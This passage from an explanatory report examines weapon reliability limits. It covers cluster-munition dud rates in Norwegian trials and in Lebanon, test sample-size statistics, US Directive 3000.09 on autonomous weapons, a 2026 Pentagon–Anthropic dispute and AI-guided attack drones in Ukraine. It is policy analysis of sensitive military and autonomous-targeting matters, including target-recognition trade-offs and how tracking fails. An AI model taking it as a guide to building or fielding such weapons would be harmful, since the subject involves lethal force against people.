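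Norway told a CCW meeting in 2004 that it had set a national limit of 1% on duds in any climate and on any terrain. News then emerged that a British trial on a Norwegian range had produced a failure rate of 2.3%, and that a test of Norway's M85 bomblets had produced 2.04%. The defence minister ordered a larger trial in 2006. Soldiers fired 192 shells at a flat gravel field where acoustic and optical sensors recorded every detonation. Of 9,408 bomblets, 104 failed to explode, a rate of 1.11%.

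Israel fired M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006 but did not publish how many or where, so King and colleagues worked out the totals from debris. Each shell held 49 bomblets and left behind an empty casing and a separate base section. A clearance team searched the surface and the top 20 centimetres of soil and mapped the shell parts and duds. It also counted duds that other teams had already removed, if it could confirm their positions. At three sites the evidence was good enough to calculate a failure rate, and the results were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. Together, these sites had 42 duds from at most 392 bomblets, or about 11%.

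That is roughly ten times the rate in the Norwegian trial. The method probably understated the problem in one respect, because the researchers counted only shells that had opened normally. At one site they left out 43 duds from three shells that had hit the ground unopened or opened too low. Including them would have raised the failure rate there from 12.2% to 25%.

The measured failure rate may also be too high. The researchers opposed a percentage limit in the treaty, and they studied only three sites. They also worked from reports of unexploded bomblets, so their data excluded any place where every bomblet had exploded. This selection bias is too small to explain the result. If the true rate were 1%, about 39% of shells would leave at least one dud, and counting only those shells would raise the apparent rate to about 2.6%. Only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds,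 as one did. Another clearance organisation estimated 1.5–3% at a different site after a brief visit, though it expected a full search to find more. The average for all of Lebanon may therefore have been below 10%, but it was very unlikely to have been 1%.

### Why the tests were wrong

The design of the trial explains part of the gap. The bomblets in Norway landed on hard gravel, which suits a fuse that works on impact, so very few needed the self-destruct mechanism. It was triggered in 35 of 9,408 bomblets and worked in 26 of them. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%. The mechanism was supposed to justify an exemption, but it made little difference in the trial, and 35 cases were too few to measure its reliability well.

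The self-destruct mechanism was not a fully independent back-up, because it could work only if the bomblet had armed and it used the same detonator as the impact fuse. Many duds in Lebanon had never armed because bomblets had damaged one another as they left the shell, or because fragments from a nearby explosion had hit them.

The failure rate also rose with the force of firing. In Norway it was 0.92% with a medium propellant charge and 1.47% with a higher one, which made the shell spin faster and put more strain on the fuses. Israel had longer-barrelled guns that could use a still higher charge, but King and colleagues did not know which charges Israeli crews had used.

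Ground conditions probably explain less of the failure rate than one might expect, because soft soil and thick vegetation make impact fuses fail, and the Lebanese sites were mostly stony and hard. The gun crews were also professionals under little pressure, and the ammunition was in good condition, so the failure rate could well be higher in other wars.

The duds also differed in condition. In Norway only nine of the 104 duds were armed, or about 0.1% of all bomblets fired. In Lebanon about half were armed, or roughly 5% of the bomblets. Armed duds were thus about 50 times as common in Lebanon, while unarmed duds were only about five times as common. This suggests that the explosive parts, such as the shared detonator, were faulty as well as the moving ones. The Lebanese bomblets were six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones, and the burning delay in a self-destruct mechanism is sensitive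 to age, but the researchers doubted that this small age difference mattered much. They could show how individual bomblets had failed, but not how much each cause had added to the total.

Governments and manufacturers also disagreed about which duds to count. The M85's manufacturer quoted a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which included only armed duds. In May 2007 Germany proposed a CCW protocol with a 1% limit on "dangerous" duds. Under such a rule, a test of 5,000 bomblets that left 350 duds, 35 of them armed, would pass with a rate of 0.7%, although 7% of the bomblets had failed. Norwegian scientists tested the assumption that unarmed duds are not dangerous by putting 133 of them, of two types, in cement mixers for up to half an hour each, to imitate rough handling and transport. They expected none to explode, but 32 did.

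### How many trials prove a failure rate

If a weapon fails with probability p, and each trial is independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough successful trials that a weapon failing at exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of matching them:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

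For a limit of 1%, this gives 299 trials without a failure. For one in 1,000, it gives 2,995. A good approximation is three divided by the failure rate. If any trial fails, testers need more of them, as King and colleagues calculated:

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 157 | 208 | 257 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
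| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |

A weapon that meets the limit can still fail such a test. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, it would get through 299 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. A measured rate just below the limit is also weak evidence that the true rate is below it. The M85s that Norway fired with the medium charge produced 58 duds from 6,272 bomblets, or 0.92%, but bomblets with a true failure rate of 1% would produce 58 or fewer duds in a sample that size about 30% of the time.

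The calculation also depends on the trials resembling use. The Norwegian trial tested 9,408 bomblets, which gave a narrow 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 1.3%, but that failure rate was for certain shells, fired at certain charges, onto gravel. Firing another 100,000 bomblets at the same field would have narrowed the interval without bringing it any closer to the rate in Lebanon. No formula can correct this error, because it comes from the test conditions rather than the sample size.

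The weapon must also stay the same between the trials and its use. Bomblets change slowly as they age, but the developers of an autonomous weapon may alter its software every few weeks. If an update could affect how the weapon recognises targets, the 299 earlier successes are evidence only about the previous version.

Independent trials are also harder to achieve with software. Each of 299 dropped bomblets can reveal a manufacturing defect, but copies of the same program tend to fail together, so running an autonomous weapon past the same parked tank 299 times is closer to a single trial. Testers would need 299 situations drawn at random from those the weapon will encounter in war, and nobody has a complete list of them.

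Cost is another obstacle. King and colleagues thought it would be too expensive to fire enough advanced cluster munitions to prove a low failure rate. Simulated trials are cheap, but their results depend on how closely the simulated battlefield matches a real one.

### Design rules instead of a percentage

In May 2008 the negotiators in Dublin adopted a treaty with no failure rate in it. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans cluster munitions in general, but its Article 2(2)(c) exempts a weapon that has all of these characteristics:

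- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaigns for the ban, stresses in *What is a cluster bomb?* that meeting four of the five criteria is not enough. The M85 shell meets none. It holds 49 bomblets of about 300 grams each, which have no target sensor and rely on a burning charge rather than electronics to self-destruct.

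The exemption mainly concerns sensor-fuzed weapons. In a typical design, an artillery shell releases two submunitions that scan the ground as they fall and fire at an object that matches the profile of an armoured vehicle, so each submunition is an autonomous weapon. The negotiators accepted the exemption because a submunition that searches for one vehicle should cause less harm over a wide area than dozens that explode wherever they land.

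Design rules are much easier to enforce than a limit on the failure rate. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions and look for a battery without firing anything. But a weapon can meet all five of the convention's criteria and still leave many duds. The convention also sets no limit on how often the sensor may select the wrong vehicle, although the exemption depends on the submunition's ability to select a target.

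Several large military powers did not join the convention and negotiated separately in the CCW. A draft protocol by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2010) would have exempted weapons described in a technical annex, but governments never agreed on a final text. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counts 124 countries as members of the convention. Basmaci and Chappell, in *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*, count 111 that have ratified it, so the higher figure probably includes countries that have only signed. Lithuania withdrew in 2025, citing the threat from Russia.

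### The American 1% rule

The United States did not join the convention and relied on failure-rate limits instead. In January 2001, Defense Secretary William Cohen set a goal that at least 99% of submunitions in future weapons should explode as intended. The goal did not cover existing stocks. Defense Secretary Robert Gates adopted a stricter policy in July 2008, less than two months after the Dublin conference. The Defense Department's *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008) announced that 99% of all bomblets would have to explode by 2018. After that year, American forces could not use cluster munitions that left more than 1% unexploded, and commanders could not waive the rule.

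The department dropped this requirement about a year before it would have taken effect. On 30 November 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan decided that the armed forces would keep their existing cluster munitions until they had more reliable replacements, and he set no new deadline. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions* quotes his argument that the United States must not lose its advantage over potential adversaries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019), the new policy "essentially reversed" the old one, because commanders could use weapons with failure rates above the 1% limit to meet immediate needs in extreme situations.

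Congress had separately applied the figure to exports, barring the sale or transfer of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1%. Senator Welch of Vermont describes this law in *Statement on Cluster Munitions* (2026), which he submitted to the Congressional Record in September. A president can override the ban, and Basmaci and Chappell report that President Biden did so at least seven times to supply Ukraine. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* (2022) found that, by August 2022, Biden had not reviewed the 2017 policy on American use.

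As of 2026, the 1% limit restricts exports, subject to presidential waivers, but not use by American forces in situations that commanders consider extreme. The department has started buying cluster munitions again. In September 2025 it awarded Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, a contract worth up to $829.1 million for the XM1208, an artillery shell with nine submunitions. In December the Army began looking for American suppliers that could make 30,000 a year. Basmaci and Chappell, who oppose the purchase, want Congress to find out the dud rates of the weapons the United States holds.

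The numerical limit did not stop Shanahan from reversing the policy, but it made the reversal easy to see. If Gates had required only "sufficiently reliable" bomblets, Shanahan could have kept the same stockpile and declared that it complied.

### Could autonomous weapons have a failure-rate limit?

A similar limit for autonomous weapons would need a definition of failure that different observers could apply consistently. Clearance teams can find, photograph and count duds, but governments still argued over which duds mattered. Deciding whether a weapon hit the wrong target can require knowing whether a man was fighting or surrendering, what was inside a lorry, or how much civilian harm the military advantage could justify. Competent investigators might disagree, and the attack may have destroyed the evidence.

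As with Patriot, the share of attacks that are mistaken also depends on how many harmless objects the weapon observes. Suppose a weapon recognises 99% of the tanks it observes and mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a tank. In a desert with 100 tanks and 100 lorries, it would attack 99 tanks and, on average, 0.1 lorries, so about 0.1% of its attacks would be mistaken. On a busy road with ten tanks and 10,000 lorries, it would attack about ten of each, so about half of its attacks would be mistaken. The same software would meet a 1% limit in the desert but not on the road. A rule could set the limit for a stated environment, but governments would have to agree on the environments, and armies would have to use the weapon only there.

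A percentage limit also doesn't cap the total number of duds. King and colleagues calculate that even a 1% failure rate among the roughly four million bomblets Israel fired into Lebanon would have left about 40,000 duds. They also cite field researchers who thought the promise of a low failure rate had led British forces in Iraq to use the M85 less carefully. An approved error rate for autonomous weapons could encourage armies to use them in larger numbers and in places with more civilians.

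Still, Norway's experience supports setting numerical limits. Its government had committed to a maximum failure rate of 1%, so it could not explain away a test result of 1.11%, and it extended its suspension of the weapon. Neither the American directive on autonomy in weapons nor the current draft from the Geneva talks contains a numerical limit that a weapon could fail in a test.

A failure-rate limit could work for the parts of an autonomous weapon whose failures are as easy to recognise as a dud. The closest parallel to the mine protocol would be a rule that no more than one weapon in 1,000 may remain able to attack after its permitted time has run out. Similar rules could cover leaving a permitted area or failing to stop when ordered. Testers could check the time limit with unarmed weapons and without legal judgement, but they would need 2,995 successful trials in realistic conditions,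 including jamming. These rules would limit where and for how long a weapon could make mistakes, but they would not make it better at choosing targets within those limits.

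## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

The most detailed national rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense, which Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued in November 2012. A directive is an internal order that binds the department's officials and commanders, and the department's leaders can change it without asking Congress. In January 2023 the department replaced the directive with a revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The revised version lists the kinds of evidence that officials must see before a weapon enters development and again before troops receive it. It mostly leaves those officials to decide how much evidence is enough, and it sets no maximum failure rate like those for mines and bomblets.

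President Trump ordered another revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and required a review every year after that. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest known. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. The memorandum addresses the "Secretary of War" because the department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

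### What the directive tries to prevent

The directive aims to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, as did the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The 2023 definition of an unintended engagement covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, and collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

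Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition that can search a 10-by-10-kilometre square of countryside for up to 40 minutes. It carries a camera and a machine-learning model trained to recognise one type of mobile missile launcher. When it finds a match, it dives and explodes without human approval.

If a munition sent to destroy launchers hits a farmer's lorry, the engagement is plainly unintended. If it hits a launcher parked beside an occupied school, the target is correct, but the harm to the children may still make the engagement unintended. A strike on an enemy fuel tanker is harder to classify. The tanker is probably a lawful target, but the commander sent the munition after launchers, and the directive's definition depends on what commanders and operators intended. Testers who counted only unlawful strikes would miss this error. To score a trial properly, they need a written account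 of what the commander would want, detailed enough to cover tankers, decoys and burnt-out launchers.

The directive also uses "minimise" in a weak sense. Its glossary defines the word as reducing the risk of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never engaging targets. This is reasonable, since a failure to fire can also kill people, as it did at Dhahran. But how strict the requirement is then depends on who decides what risk is acceptable. The directive assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Numerical limits may therefore exist for particular weapons, but the directive contains none.

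### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this approval. The operator can select an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count as a specific group, so a munition that searches for a type of launcher is autonomous. The same munition would be semi-autonomous if an operator picked out one launcher on a screen and sent the munition to attack it.

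The classification therefore depends on both what a weapon can do and how the department intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack.

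Just Security also describes a case that the definitions do not settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the army could treat the swarm as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review, even though the drones would be doing much the same job as the imagined munition.

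The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber weapons or unguided munitions. It does apply to the following autonomous weapons, but they don't need senior review:

- Weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment.
- Weapons under an operator's supervision that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again firing only at equipment.
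- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Patriot in automatic mode appears to fit the first exemption because it defends places with people in them, targets missiles and aircraft, and can be stopped by its crew. The need for speed justifies some exemption, but the 2003 shootdowns happened under this kind of supervision. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review, but no group of senior officials has to assess whether supervision will work in practice.

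The imagined munition attacks vehicles in enemy territory, so no exemption covers it.

### What the Army would have to show

The two senior reviews ask similar questions, but the first is mainly about designs and plans, and the second is about results.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
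| Human judgement | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls and the training allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon, and shown that engineers can correct its software quickly |
| Failures | The design addresses them | Safety and security measures are in place, and someone monitors for changes |
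| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

At the first review, the Army has to show that the munition's design will allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive does not define. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement varies with the situation. The Army could argue that a commander exercises judgement by using recent intelligence to choose the square, the 40 minutes and the type of launcher. Under this wording, reviewers might accept that argument for a desert and reject it for farmland full of lorries.

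The next requirement is that the munition complete its attacks within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The time limit is easier to meet because it requires only a reliable clock. To stay inside the square, the munition must track its position, and an enemy who jams satellite navigation can make it drift across the boundary. The Army would need to show that the munition detects when it has lost its position. If the enemy has also jammed the radio, the munition can't get operator input, so the designers must give it a safe way to stop, such as disarming itself and landing. The directive sets no figure for how often the munition may stray. The requirement covers only time and area, so a munition that hits the wrong lorry inside the square can still meet it.

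Reviewers must therefore also check that the design and the plan for using the weapon take account of risks to "non-targets". Most recognition software gives each object a score, and the developers choose how high the score must be before the munition attacks. Suppose that at a low setting the model recognises 90% of launchers but mistakes one lorry in 500 for a launcher, while at a high setting it recognises 60% and mistakes one lorry in 10,000. In a square with three launchers and 500 lorries, a large batch of munitions would find on average:

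| Setting | Launchers attacked | Lorries attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.7 | 1 |
| High | 1.8 | 0.05 |

At the high setting, about one more launcher survives, and it may later be used to kill people. The directive's standard of acceptable risk "while meeting mission objectives" could justify either setting, depending on how badly the Army needs to destroy all three launchers.

### Verification, validation and testing

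The directive requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software. Verification means checking that a weapon matches its specification, and validation means checking that a weapon built to that specification does what its users need. The difference mattered in the Tornado shootdown, where the fault was in Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile. The software followed those criteria, so verification alone would not have found the fault.

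Developmental tests, which engineers use to find and correct faults, come next, followed by operational tests, in which ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions. Together they must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". For the munition, this means giving a team of soldiers some launchers and having them try to evade attack. They might use nets, inflatable decoys or jamming, or park among civilian lorries. To be adaptive, they would need to watch how the munition behaves, change their methods, and try again after the developers have responded, which a single scripted day would not allow. The directive does not specify how many rounds of testing this should take or how skilled the opposing team should be.

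If the munition flies 60 realistic missions and never attacks the wrong object, the sample-size calculation for bomblets shows with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 5% per mission. If the Army plans to launch 400 munitions, a 5% rate would mean about 20 wrong attacks. The reviewers must decide whether 60 missions are enough. The directive requires them to match the standard to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so they should demand more evidence for use near a town than over an empty desert. It gives no method for converting those consequences into a number of missions.

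The requirements for controls and training are more concrete. The display must show "what actions operators need to perform and which actions the system will perform", report the weapon's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Such a display would have helped in 2003, when a Patriot officer ordered launchers to be ready without realising that the batteries were in automatic mode. The Army could test the munition's display by stopping a trial at random moments and asking soldiers what the weapon will do next. These soldiers should have only the normal training, because a display that its designers understand may still confuse others. The Army must also certify that operators have been trained, but the directive does not set a number of training hours or a pass mark.

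The second senior review follows these tests. The Army cannot avoid it by calling the munition a prototype, because the directive's definition of fielding includes prototypes that troops put into operational use.

### Testing again after the software changes

Developers of a recognition model will want to change it as soon as the enemy adapts. Suppose the enemy welds metal frames onto its launchers after a month of war, and the developers retrain the model on 2,000 new pictures. The directive requires "appropriate" testing of any such change to make sure critical safety features still work.

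Some of the detailed rules for these tests suit older kinds of software better than software that is retrained. Testers must look for new "operating states", such as searching, tracking or attacking, and test each one. A change in how the weapon moves between states may also require new operational tests of the whole weapon. Retraining may leave the states and their order unchanged, but the munition may now classify some tractors differently. The general duty to test changes covers this case, but testers get little help from the more specific rules in deciding how many of the original 60 missions to repeat.

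A weapon needs a new senior review only if its software, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside its earlier approval. The need for review therefore depends on how broad that approval was. If officials approved the munition against one launcher type in open desert, moving it to farmland should require a new review, but if they approved it for "military vehicles in rural areas", the Army could change nearly everything about it without one.

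The directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, so that they can correct dangerous behaviour. Quick reprogramming conflicts with the requirement to retest. If a new version is ready every week and a proper test takes a month, the Army must either send troops into combat with software it knows is out of date or accept a smaller test.

### Criticisms and the department's replies

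Critics have called the directive both too permissive and too restrictive. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted national law with real prohibitions, and noted that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones extensively. According to Lawfare, some leaders in the department had seen the 2012 version as a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous weapons at all. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group to guide officials through the reviews, but set no major new limits on what they could approve.

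Michael Horowitz, the official who led the revision, defended the directive's flexibility. Before the revision came out, he told Breaking Defense that the directive's basic approach was sound. In 2026, after leaving the department, he said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he was not very worried about another rewrite, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. His trust has some basis, since commanders have every reason to avoid a weapon that might kill their own troops. But the Army had the same reason in 2003, when it sent Patriot to war without correcting an identification fault that its own tests had revealed.

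Outsiders also can't check how officials apply the words "sufficient" and "appropriate". In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a department spokesperson said that the directive ensured the safe, responsible and lawful development of autonomous weapons, but declined to discuss any particular weapon's review. A government has good reasons to hide a weapon's weak points from an enemy, but it could still publish how many weapons officials have reviewed and how many they have rejected. Without those totals, outsiders can't tell whether the review is demanding or a formality. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and no official statement that it had not.

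The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define such a need, set a time limit or require the department to publish the waiver. Human Rights Watch asked for more transparency and for limits on waivers. The separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply after a waiver, so under its own rules the Army could not lawfully use one to skip the munition's trials. But a waiver would remove the review by officials who would have asked whether 60 missions were enough, probably during a war, when developers are in the greatest hurry.

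The department sometimes describes its own rules as stricter than they are. In June 2026 an official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this, and the senior review exists to approve weapons that work without a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. The official may have meant only that a person always activates the weapon, which is also true of landmines.

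Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. Officials said that AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The directive's requirements for weapons include the department's AI principles and responsible-AI strategy, so such gaps could also weaken the reviews.

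### The testing office

Much of the directive relies on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the armed services buying the weapons. The office oversees standards for realistic tests, judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and approves the test plans for the largest programmes. It also decides what data the services collect after fielding and when a software change needs more tests.

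In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46, arguing that some of its work duplicated others' work. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the department's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two thirds.

These cuts may leave fewer independent people to examine test results. They do not cancel any tests directly, because the armed services carry out most tests and the directive still requires them. But the service that has paid for the munition, and whose soldiers are waiting for it, would have more say over whether its opposing team tried hard enough. A small office must also choose which programmes to watch, and it is less likely to watch a cheap munition than a new fighter aircraft, although the Army may buy thousands of munitions and change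 their software much more often.

The evaluators' work is likely to grow. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department plans to bring its drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters, which should begin operating by October 2027. The headquarters' mission includes building uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. If officials approve more weapons with fewer evaluators, each evaluator will have less time for the questions that the directive leaves to judgement.

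Some members of Congress want to put the requirements into law, which would prevent a defence secretary from removing them alone. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the senior review a legal requirement and make the testing office responsible for checking that weapons work against adaptive enemies. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, and the department to collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The data on near misses could be especially useful because they would show how many mistakes were prevented, a count that nobody published for Patriot.

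The presidential memorandum of the same month gives more weight to speed. It calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires AI systems to be reliable and robust. It defines reliability in the usual way, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. Robustness is the harder requirement for the imagined munition, because its training pictures may not include snow, smoke or some of the vehicles it encounters.

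A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask whether a 90-day rewrite would shorten testing and lead to friendly fire (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an enemy might trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would expel US forces. Ordinary reliability tests would miss this danger, because an error that is very rare in normal use could happen whenever the enemy wanted it to. About a week later, Gallego told NOTUS that he had not had an answer.

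### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the department and Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, came into open conflict over who decides whether a weapon is reliable enough. The Arms Control Association traces the conflict to an order of 9 January, in which Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its contract's restrictions on mass surveillance within the United States and on fully autonomous weapons.

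Anthropic did not object to all military work or argue that fully autonomous weapons were always wrong. NOTUS reports that American forces have used Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT to help analyse data and identify likely targets, including in the war with Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to control them. The department replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, and that a supplier could not dictate which lawful operations the armed forces carried out.

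When Anthropic held to its position, the department declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. Trump also told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second, related designation while it considered the case.

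The phrase "any lawful use" does not address Amodei's argument about reliability, because the law of armed conflict does not specify how reliable a weapon must be. The department's own directive is a better answer. If a general-purpose model is too unreliable to choose targets, the tests should reveal it and the reviewers should refuse approval. The reviewers would also judge a particular weapon in a particular setting, whereas Anthropic's restriction applied to every fully autonomous weapon, including any that tests might show to be safe. But a supplier has little reason to rely on reviews that it cannot see, that the deputy secretary can waive, and that depend on a testing office with half its former staff. The supplier may also know about faults in its model that the weapon's testers would not think to look for.

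The June memorandum supported the department's position. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes it as seeking closer work with AI companies that comply with the department's demands. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. They must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps reliability, because an unannounced update from the supplier could invalidate earlier tests. However, a company that discovered a dangerous fault in its model could not switch the model off without first getting the government's approval.

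## Attack drones in Ukraine that recognise targets by camera

Russia and Ukraine are both testing fully autonomous offensive weapons on each other, while the United States has never confirmed using one. Most AI-guided drones in the war still attack a target that a person has chosen, but a few search for a target themselves. The two types have similar cameras and computers and share much of their software, so engineers can move from the first type to the second fairly easily. Doing so removes the last person who looks at the target before the attack.

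### Drones that lock on to a chosen target

Radio jamming is the main reason for putting AI on these drones. The pilot of an ordinary attack drone steers it by its camera feed over a radio link. When the enemy jams the link with radio noise, the drone usually crashes or misses. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) quotes a Slovak volunteer who left a Ukrainian drone team in early 2025 "a bit disillusioned" by how easily this happened. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that both armies also hunt drone pilots, which gives each army a second reason to depend less on pilots.

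With lock-on guidance, a drone can finish its attack after losing the link to its pilot. The pilot marks the target on the screen, and the onboard computer stores the target's appearance. In each new frame, the software looks for the best match near the target's last position and steers the drone towards it. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* (2026) describes drones that do this over the final several hundred metres and can lock on to people as well as vehicles. The American directive would class them as semi-autonomous because an operator has selected the individual target.

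A New York Times Magazine article reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes an attack in which a drone called the Bumblebee lost contact with its two Ukrainian operators while descending on a warehouse in Borysivka. It continued without them and hit an outside wall. Piloted drones had already missed the building. Nobody could tell whether the explosion had hurt any Russians, but one operator expected them to move. Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google head Eric Schmidt, makes the Bumblebee. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) notes that the drone can work with or without a pilot.

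Lock-on drones have spread quickly. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 with AI that year, equal to about 0.5% of the number built. An analyst told Breaking Defense that the armed forces wanted at least half of their 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that neither side was yet using such drones at scale. Axe dates large-scale use of lock-on to later that year for short-range drones, and to 2026 for fixed-wing drones that reach up to 150 miles behind the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports more than 70 AI systems in use and sets a goal of computer vision on every front-line drone.

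CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is the source of the most widely quoted hit rates. It found that automatic guidance had raised the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, so a unit could destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers who sell the equipment, not from a controlled trial, and a strike within a "reasonable radius" counted as a success.

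Other accounts are less favourable. CSIS gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat, but a Ukrainian developer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War reported in May 2025 that the cameras on small drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. He called the technology "raw" and said it had trouble following moving targets. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* also found that the drones could not reliably hit moving targets. Axe's account of drones striking Russian supply convoys since spring 2026 suggests that they have improved, although military units tend to publish videos only of their hits.

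None of these figures measures how often the target was the wrong one. A 75% hit rate means that three in four drones reached whatever the pilot had marked, which could have been a civilian's vehicle.

The tracking software can also lose its target. In a video from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved into a pile of debris at the last moment. Nobody outside Russia knows the cause, but a tracker that follows the best match in each frame can jump to another object if smoke or a change of angle makes that object match better.

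The pilot's choice is a weaker safeguard when the software proposes the target. A Ukrainian quoted by Мартищенко in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* was delighted that the AI could detect a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it when the user might not see it. A pilot who approves a target without being able to see it has no more information than the crew that shot down the Tornado.

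### Drones that choose their own targets

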